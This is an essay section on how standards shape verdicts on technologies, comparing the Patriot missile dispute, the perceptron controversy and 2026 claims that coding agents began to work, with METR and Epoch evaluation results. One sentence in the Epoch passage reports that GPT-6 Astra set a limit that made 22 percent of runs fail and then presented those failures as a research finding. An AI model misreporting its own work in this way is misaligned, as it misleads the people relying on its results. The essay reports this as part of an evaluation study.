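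Their own example is a trial of budgets for hospital doctors in Britain's National Health Service. The organisers abandoned the trial in one of three districts and found no firm evidence that doctors had changed their practices. In their report, they blamed an unusual reorganisation of the health service, and an evaluation group still recommended the system as sound "in principle". People can thus point to differences between test and use either to reject a good result or to excuse a bad one. The chapter also acknowledges that it presents the trial as more like a scientific experiment than the director did, since he preferred to call it a learning process.

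The Patriot had passed tests before the war, including one at the White Sands range in New Mexico in which it intercepted a Lance, an American short-range missile. That result was a guide to combat only if Iraq's missiles behaved like a Lance, and a missile that breaks up on the way down behaves differently.

Running time was another difference between trials and combat, and at Dhahran it was fatal. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure there to a software fault that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours and searched for the Scud in the wrong place, so it never fired. A trial of an hour or two could have gone well. Army officials had received Israeli data about some loss of accuracy two weeks earlier. A group can be wrong about which differences to take into account, and here the fault affected tracking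 whether or not anyone thought running time mattered.

After the war, people treated the fighting as a test of later missile defences. Stein and colleagues agreed with the panel that it was little guide to how newer Patriots would perform, because engineers had since changed the system. That conclusion suited Raytheon, but it was also reasonable. Good test results need the same caution. The watchdog group POGO describes a later defence system, sold by Lockheed Martin, that hit 12 of 12 targets in tests between 2007 and 2015 but struggled in combat. The same problem arises when people use an AI benchmark to predict how well a system will do real work.

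Collins and Pinch also apply what they call the experimenter's regress. People cannot be sure that a test was done properly until they know what result it should have given, but they need the test to find that out. The argument over the videos was partly circular in this way, since people who trusted the Army's claimed kills had reason to distrust the footage. The unexploded warhead avoids this problem, because the Army learned what had happened to it without the video and could have used it to check the method.

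### The realist objection

A realist in this dispute holds that machines have properties and effects regardless of how people interpret them. Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computers, defended this view in a 1992 exchange in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, arguing that it is much easier to kill soldiers with bullets than with roses. Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar replied that any account of what a gun did to someone is an interpretation, so nobody can appeal to effects that are free of interpretation.

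Grint and Woolgar are right that every Patriot score is somebody's interpretation of craters, printouts or video frames. But some of what happened didn't depend on those interpretations, since the explosion at Dhahran killed people before any official had scored it.

In 2001 the sociologist Ian Hutchby proposed a middle position based on "affordances", a term from the psychology of perception for what an object makes possible for someone. He argued that people can read a technology in different ways, but its affordances limit what they can do with it. The Patriot's pellets fit this description well, since they can pierce a warhead a few metres in front of them but cannot catch one that has already passed, however people interpret the missile. Hutchby's proposal is less help with counting kills, because knowing what a design permits does not show which of the permitted outcomes occurred on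 a particular night.

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey distinguishes positions that tend to get confused in this debate. He puts SCOT among the "strong" forms of constructivism, which explain what happened to a technology without any reference to its real properties. "Mild" constructivists also study how social factors shape technology, but they allow non-social causes in their explanations. Brey treats actor-network theory, which gives people, devices and natural forces similar roles in an explanation, as a third approach.

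A mild constructivist could say that the Army lowered its score partly because Patriots had missed, and could still examine why the Army had relied on its own Patriot office and on Raytheon to assess the missile. An actor-network theorist would add that the Scuds' tendency to break up shaped the dispute as much as any official did. Both accounts fit the evidence better than strong constructivism, which cannot use the misses to explain the lower score.

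The case therefore supports the weak reading. People chose the standards for judging the Patriot, but their beliefs did not determine how many warheads it destroyed. When the Army reduced its score from 96 to 59 percent, it was correcting a count of past events, which makes sense only if the earlier count could be wrong. Collins and Pinch's argument is mainly about knowledge, and there can be a true number of kills even if nobody knows it.

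They go too far, though, in saying that we "cannot have" a clean scientific answer. Sullivan and colleagues thought that combining the videos with the Army's classified records could resolve the disagreement. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to carry out such a study. The Department of Defense replied that the study would add little to what was already known, and kept 59 percent as its official figure.

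## The perceptron, judged a failure in 1969 and revived in the 1980s

People can disagree about what a mathematical proof means, even though it leaves less room for argument than a count of missile hits. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began developing the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise patterns, at Cornell University in 1957. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a book of theorems about what it could not do. Many researchers in artificial intelligence took the book to show that neural networks, the family of machines that includes the perceptron, were not worth pursuing. Less than twenty years later neural networks were a busy field again, although the theorems were still valid.

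### One unit and four inequalities

A perceptron unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, θ. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure succeeds after a finite number of corrections if some set of weights gives the right answers.

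For the function "exclusive or", no such weights exist. The output has to be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, which sets four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

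Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's sum. If both inputs also reach the output unit directly with weights of 1, its sum is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer each time. Researchers knew this years before 1969. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) cites a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and added that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

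### What Minsky and Papert proved

According to Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had 400 photocells in a square grid, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 photocells through partly random wiring. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units, so the machine had a single trainable layer.

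Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked what a perceptron could compute if each association unit took input from only a limited part of the picture. Without such a limit, one unit could take input from the whole picture and be defined as giving the answer. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity (whether the number of black points is odd or even) only if at least one association unit takes input from every point in the picture. They also proved that for connectedness (whether all the black parts of a figure join up), the number of points that some unit has to take input from grows with the size of the picture.

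Their simplest proof about connectedness has the same structure as the one for exclusive or. It assumes that each association unit takes input from only a small circle of the image, and it starts with a long figure in two separate pieces. Changing the left end would join the pieces, and so would changing the right end, but changing both would leave the figure in two pieces. No unit takes input from both ends, so the two changes add to the total independently. If either change alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together push it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

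Despite these theorems, a network with hidden units can compute parity. It can have one hidden unit for each possible count of black points, so that the first fires when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. If the output unit adds their signals with alternating weights of +1 and −1, the sum is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. For the Mark I's grid, this would take 400 hidden units, each connected to every photocell. The design is consistent with the parity theorem, but it does not meet Minsky and Papert's standard that each unit should be connected to only a small part of the picture. They had a good reason for choosing that standard, because wiring every unit to every point soon requires a very large number of connections.

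Minsky and Papert offered a conjecture about networks with several trainable layers. In a passage that Olazaran examines closely, they reported their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called explaining or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about training such networks.

### What each group wanted from the machine

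*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) applied the ideas of interpretive flexibility and closure to the dispute. Olazaran's thesis describes the groups in detail. Rosenblatt's group at Cornell, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) all built neural networks. Their opponents supported symbolic AI and wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Minsky was the leading critic of the perceptron among them. Military agencies paid for much of the work on both sides.

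David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, answered Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, or whether a complicated spiral is one connected piece. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so a machine that failed at these tasks might still be a good model of it. Minsky and Papert compared the perceptron with an ordinary computer, which can check connectedness step by step with very little memory. Block also complained that they had treated the single-layer machine as the final structure, though its builders saw it as a first step.

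His argument works better for parity than for connectedness. People easily see that two separate blobs are two objects, and in 1962 Rosenblatt had listed separating a figure from its background among the most baffling obstacles to further progress. The connectedness theorem therefore concerned a weakness that Rosenblatt himself considered important.

In the end, neither side disputed the mathematics. Block questioned the importance of the theorems but not their proofs. Minsky at first doubted Rosenblatt's claim that training would always find suitable weights if they existed, but later agreed that it was correct. The groups could argue about whether a perceptron ought to compute parity, but no choice of two weights and a threshold could satisfy all four inequalities.

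Publicity had also raised the standard people judged the machine by. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported a computer simulation that correctly told whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. According to the same report, Rosenblatt expected later perceptrons to recognise people and, after one more difficult step, to translate speech instantly. But the perceptron compared figures by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to the other side of the grid. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and his 1962 book set out fifteen unsolved problems, so its readers would have expected a very different machine from the one described in the newspaper.

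### How the theorems became a verdict on the field

Neural network research was already in decline when *Perceptrons* appeared, and the book helped to finish it. Two of the three groups that might have answered the book had left the field. Rosen's group gave up neural networks in about 1966, when its money was running out and progress had slowed. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Widrow's group turned to signal processing. Minsky's arguments had circulated for years, and *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) already contained some of the book's results.

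Widrow's change of subject is a good example of closure by redefinition. He and his student Marcian Hoff had invented a training rule for single units. Such a unit, without its threshold, proved very useful for adjusting antennas, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used these units to correct signals and cancel echoes on telephone lines. The limits that had made single-layer networks look hopeless as intelligent machines did not matter for these tasks, and the rule became a commercial success in modems.

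Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but could not pay for the large machine he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could provide about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA favoured symbolic AI and also supported Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt failed to attract funding on ARPA's scale because he did not promise practical applications. That failure came well before Minsky and Papert's book was published, so the book cannot have caused it. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget was another setback, because it required military research to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

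Papert admitted in 1988 that he and Minsky had written the book partly because they thought misguided applications of neural networks were wasting money and effort. This motive doesn't make the theorems less true, but it helps explain why they spent years proving them and why their readers were ready to draw a broad conclusion. Symbolic programs were making visible progress on digital computers, which gave funders and students an alternative to neural networks.

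Olazaran concludes that the official reading of the dispute, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that the field must be abandoned, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. He draws on Pinch's distinction between two ways of treating a disputed result. As Triple Ampersand explains it, researchers who work on the result treat it as open and argue about its details, while those outside the area treat it as settled history. Both groups could accurately cite *Perceptrons* for its theorems, but only those outside the area could cite it as the end of neural networks.

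A writer on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps recalls that for almost 25 years, people who presented work on multilayer perceptrons were likely to be asked, "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" Papert objected to the standard history, which he parodies in *One AI or Many?*, on Daily Papert, as a fairy tale about two sister sciences. He also complained that people in AI had taken his and Minsky's book as proof that neural networks were universally bad. By 1988 he had an obvious reason to distance himself from that reading, but he was right that the theorems did not support it.

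### Whether the machines were simply too weak

The opposing explanation is that neural networks failed in the 1960s because nobody could make them do enough, and would have failed whatever anyone thought of them. The best evidence comes from their supporters. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with more than one adjustable layer and never succeeded. Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson said much the same about SRI. These researchers believed in neural networks and had money and machines for several years, so hostility from MIT does not explain why their training methods failed.

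There was a technical reason for the difficulty. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and gives no hint about which way to adjust a weight deep inside the network. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a successful method, called back-propagation, that replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. The slope of this curve is proportional to o(1 − o), where o is the unit's output. The method first finds the errors of the output units, then passes them backwards. A hidden unit's error signal is proportional to

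o(1 − o) × Σwδ,

where w is its weight to each output unit and δ is that unit's error signal. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the input it carries. In effect, a hidden unit gets more of the blame if it has a strong connection to an output unit that is badly wrong.

Computers may have been too weak as well. Minsky told Olazaran that back-propagation typically needs 100,000 repetitions, and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that neural networks suited early computers badly because a network has to use all its weights every time it produces an answer, while a payroll program reads each employee's record once every two weeks.

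If all 400 of the Mark I's photocells fed 512 hidden units, that layer alone would have 204,800 weights. With 100,000 repetitions and two multiplications per weight each time, training would take roughly 41 billion multiplications, or more than 11 hours at a million a second. That was a long time on an expensive machine, but not impossible. Papert, however, wrote that the 1980s demonstrations were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. Both men may be right, because a toy problem needs far less computing than a useful one. Access to computers was also partly a social matter, since symbolic AI centres had most of the access in the early years.

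The mathematics of back-propagation was also available years before the method succeeded. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho had presented a similar method in control engineering by 1969. Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, says he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky confirmed that he had known of the idea and turned it down. He said he had thought it impractical, partly because such methods tend to get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best one. By Werbos's account, his examiners were also unconvinced, and his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead. He believed that dislike of neural networks had played a part.

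The technical explanation therefore works better for the 1960s, when committed researchers could not train the networks they wanted. Closure explains more about the 1970s, when someone with a promising method found few people willing to try it. Olazaran goes further and argues that the closure of a controversy decides technical superiority, so superiority cannot cause closure. His own interviews count against this, because they show that the failures at Stanford and SRI came before closure and helped cause it.

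### The question reopens

Neural networks returned over several years. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network based on an analogy with statistical physics. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski extended the analogy to the Boltzmann machine, which Olazaran calls the first successful solution to the problem of training several layers. Back-propagation followed in 1986 and spread quickly. David Parker and Yann LeCun had developed similar techniques independently. Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to a group that set out to bring neural networks back into AI. They benefited from cheaper computers and from the trouble symbolic programs had with tasks such as vision and speech.

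The new networks performed better, but researchers had also relaxed a standard. In the 1960s they had hoped for a training method with the same guarantee that Rosenblatt had proved for one layer. Widrow said his two-layer procedure worked well in experiments, but he could not guarantee its results. Back-propagation has no guarantee either, since it can get stuck, as Minsky had warned. People accepted it because it solved enough problems in practice. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that many of their conclusions still held, and Papert objected that nobody had shown the methods would work on realistically sized problems. This was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time, although much larger networks have since worked on such problems.

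Bijker thought closure was almost irreversible, but this dispute reopened after less than two decades. One reason may be that the 1969 verdict was partly a forecast that multilayer networks would never learn. Nobody could prove that, so one good method for training them was enough to undermine it. A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, had also kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. But if the recollection on 37steps is accurate, pattern-recognition researchers were still hearing the old objection in the early 1990s, several years after back-propagation had won over other researchers.

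People now condemn the old verdict as firmly as an earlier generation accepted it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The forecast was wrong, but that does not explain why people believed it. Under the rule of symmetry, a historian has to explain the rejection and the revival of neural networks by the same kinds of cause, using what researchers could know at the time. In 1969 they knew that single-layer machines had proven limits, that able people had failed to train deeper ones, and that a rival approach had better results and more money. These were reasonable grounds to work on something else, but not to treat the question as closed.

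## Coding agents and the claim that they suddenly began to work

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The reversal he described took about a month, whereas neural networks, the technology behind language models, took years to recover from the verdict of 1969. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) dates his post to 25 February, and Willison (2026) quoted it on his programming blog the next day.

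Researchers tested coding agents both before and after that December, far more systematically than anyone tested bicycles in the 1880s. Their results make it possible to compare how much people's verdict on the agents changed with how much the agents' performance changed.

### What users said had changed

Karpathy credited the models with higher quality, more coherence over long tasks and more tenacity. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He described the task in plain English, and an agent finished it in 30 minutes. He said it would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

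His own habits had changed just as fast. According to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, erdscribe's summary of some of his earlier notes, in November he did 80 percent of his coding by hand with autocomplete and left 20 percent to agents. In December the proportions roughly reversed. He also wrote in those notes that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The Decoder contrasted this with his scepticism about agents in October.

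Everything on Karpathy's list is a matter of degree, and agents already had some coherence and tenacity before December. He reported the kind of abrupt change that the missing-piece claim predicts, but he did not name a new component, such as long-term memory, that developers had added.

New models had appeared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its measurements of a model once the model is public. Its log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was available by 19 November 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 19 December. The two companies' coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, were already several months old.

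Other programmers put the turning point elsewhere. Willison files posts on the subject under the tag "november-2025-inflection". *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on johndcook.com, describes one big improvement in the summer of 2025 and another around the turn of the year. It estimates that AI helped with 20 percent of the coding effort in August and about 60 percent after the second improvement. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, names three releases as turning points in a year: Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Fable 5 in June and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. When Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space announced that the model belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

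These dates run from the summer of 2025 to September 2026. If agents had begun to work at one moment and by one standard, the dates should agree. Several fall between November and February, which suggests that something happened then, but bloggers who write about AI read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports.

### How long a task an agent can finish

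METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores the results automatically. It pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, on which the odds of success at a task of length t are

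(H/t)<sup>k</sup>,

where H is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4<sup>1/k</sup>.

For GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum commenter tdko gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply that k was about 0.8, so the odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubled in length. If the curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort it. Still, this rough extrapolation shows how much the standard matters. A programmer who could throw away half the results could have used GPT-5 for two-hour jobs, but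 one who needed near certainty could have relied on it only for jobs of about half a minute.

Users also give models different tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success differs from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one of them mostly had tasks at which it always succeeds.

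emptysqua.re, a programming blog, summarises the early growth of the 50% horizon, which was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimates on both sides of the turn. For the latest one, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information.

| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% horizon | Source |
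|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 50 minutes | emptysqua.re |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The horizon grew about fivefold between August 2025 and February 2026, but it had been growing fast for some time. In early 2025, METR first estimated that it was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures in early 2026, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says it doubles every four months, or grows eightfold a year.

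These rates allow a rough check for a jump. If GPT-5's horizon had kept doubling every four months, the best model would have reached about 7 hours by 20 February 2026, when METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, compared with a little over 4 hours at the older pace of seven months. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only the faster prediction falls within this interval. The measurements therefore show that progress had sped up, but they give no sign of a separate leap in December.

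They cannot rule one out either, because the interval is so wide. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November, used much longer tasks. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to a little over 40 hours by early September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. That is about the working week that METR found. The horizon therefore seems to have kept growing at much the same pace after the supposed turning point.

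All of these are 50% horizons. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, though in 2026 some readers of its data thought they had begun to diverge. If the 80% horizon was growing more slowly, programmers who needed dependable results gained less that winter than the table implies.

### Whether developers worked faster

A longer horizon does not automatically help the person using the agent. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks from projects they already knew. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

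Most of the developers in the trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in an editor called Cursor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish about half of METR's 50-minute tasks, yet such tools slowed these developers down. The two results are compatible because METR sets the length of its tasks by timing people who are new to them, while the developers knew their projects well.

The trial also counts against the strong reading of SCOT. The developers had accepted the tools and judged that they worked, but their judgement did not make them faster. They may well have valued something other than speed, such as less tiring work, yet they had also said that they were faster, and their measured times showed that they were not.

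METR tried to repeat the trial in late 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR's repeat of the experiment failed because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. According to Moon (2026), between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it was. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Birchtree's *An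 update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

The refusals show that many developers had made up their minds about the tools, but they may have been wrong, since developers in the first trial had overrated their tools too. Still, turning down paid work costs a developer more than telling a researcher that a tool feels fast. METR (2026) also ran a survey on the value of AI tools, and called surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

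METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants could use AI. They had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR assigned some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast. Both models came out after December 2025, so agents kept improving substantially after Karpathy decided that they worked.

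### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Much of the evidence for better agents came from automated tests. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to solve real problems from open-source projects, and it succeeds if its changes pass the associated tests. The people who maintain a project ask for more than passing tests before they merge a change into its code.

METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, measured the difference between passing the benchmark's tests and being good enough to merge. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Because maintainers do not always agree with one another, METR also used human-written changes to estimate how often they would reject acceptable work. After this correction, roughly half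 of the AI changes that had passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, according to the summary on daily.dev.

Some of the rejections were about code quality and could be explained by a stricter standard. But in many cases the change had failed to fix the problem or had broken something else. Those changes also failed by the benchmark's own standard, but its tests had not detected the fault. As with the Patriot's trials before the Gulf War, the test results predicted performance in actual use only where the test conditions were similar.

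The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, so the study describes the period before the claimed turn. METR did not treat the result as a fundamental limit, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. It also found weaker evidence that the maintainers' verdicts had improved more slowly than the test scores. If so, anyone who followed the scores through 2025 would have overestimated how quickly agents were becoming useful. OpenAI gave up on the benchmark at about the same time. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that on 23 February 2026, two days before Karpathy's post, the company argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models, because the tests had flaws and the problems may have been in the models' training data (contamination).

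### Large jobs that agents have finished

The clearest success of 2026 was the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July. He moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with Claude writing the code and one engineer supervising. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than anyone could type. A port suits an agent because the existing program already defines what the new one should do, which makes mistakes easier to find. Even so, a team doing it by hand would have needed far longer.

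Agents have also improved by the standard of paying customers. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare an agent's work on each project with a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent, a more than sixfold rise by the same standard, though it still fell short on most projects.

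Progress on a fixed task can be very quick. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from the research group Epoch AI on Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game. Within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic level. At the hardest level the best model won 20 percent, compared with about 85 percent for top human players. Whether models seemed to have suddenly begun to work therefore depended on the difficulty level at which they were judged.

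### Stricter standards in 2026

Epoch AI applied a tougher standard to its own work. In February 2026, the month of Karpathy's post, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, including rebuilding the interactive web page for an economic model and moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho's standard was that the result had to be good enough for him to want to use it in practice, and AI failed every task. Karpathy and Ho could both have been right, since an agent can save a programmer a weekend of work without producing something its user would accept as finished.

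Epoch then ran a larger study of the same kind. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, with about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

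Hong (2026) reached the same verdict in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, finding that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. A model can improve a good deal without changing such a verdict, because work that meets most of the criteria still needs a person to repair it. The verdict changes when the model's work meets the standard. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that job to AI.

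METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the results useful. Opinions on GPT-6 Astra's software engineering were also divided, despite Latent Space's enthusiasm. Lee ranked it first on Epoch's overall index but behind Fable 5.1 on programming in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their own benchmark but still called it bad at software engineering.

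Google researchers asked instead how often models fail at easy things. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent.

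Much of that fall is to be expected when a model has to give several right answers in a row. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right each time would get four independent answers right only 89 percent of the time. The questions also make models look less reliable than they usually are, because each group was developed from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. And 73 percent of the wrong answers involved looking at pictures, which most programming does not require. Still, consistency matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, and a score for single answers doesn't show how inconsistent a model is.

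### How much of the turn was performance

Better performance was probably the largest part of the change. METR's 50% horizon grew about fivefold in half a year, and AI probably sped up experienced developers by the end of 2025 on tasks where it had slowed them down early in the year. The horizon rose fast but steadily, so the measurements do not show a sudden change. But a steady rise can take a tool past one person's threshold within a few weeks, so Karpathy could be right that coding agents began to work for him in December, even if their performance never jumped.

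The effects of better tools and better models are hard to separate. An agent needs a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets the model run commands and feeds the results back to it. METR chooses a scaffold for each model it measures, sometimes Claude Code or Codex, so its time horizons reflect the model and scaffold together. The Center for AI Safety also tested newer models with stronger scaffolds than before. Running an old model in a new scaffold would help show how much of the improvement came from each. Karpathy mostly credited the models, with some reason, since Claude Code and Codex already existed.

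Over the following months, the people who test agents mostly raised their standards, by adding longer tasks, asking for judgement or requiring consistency. This made agents look worse, so a lower standard does not explain the favourable verdict. Standards also differed between users. A programmer who reads and corrects an agent's work can accept failures that Epoch could not accept from an employee, so "basically work" and "not yet" could both be reasonable verdicts in the same year.

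The spread of opinion is the hardest part to measure. Karpathy is well known, and his post may be why many people now remember December rather than November or February. But it cannot have persuaded METR's developers to refuse to work without AI, because METR described their refusals on 24 February, the day before he posted.

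## Artificial general intelligence and who may declare it

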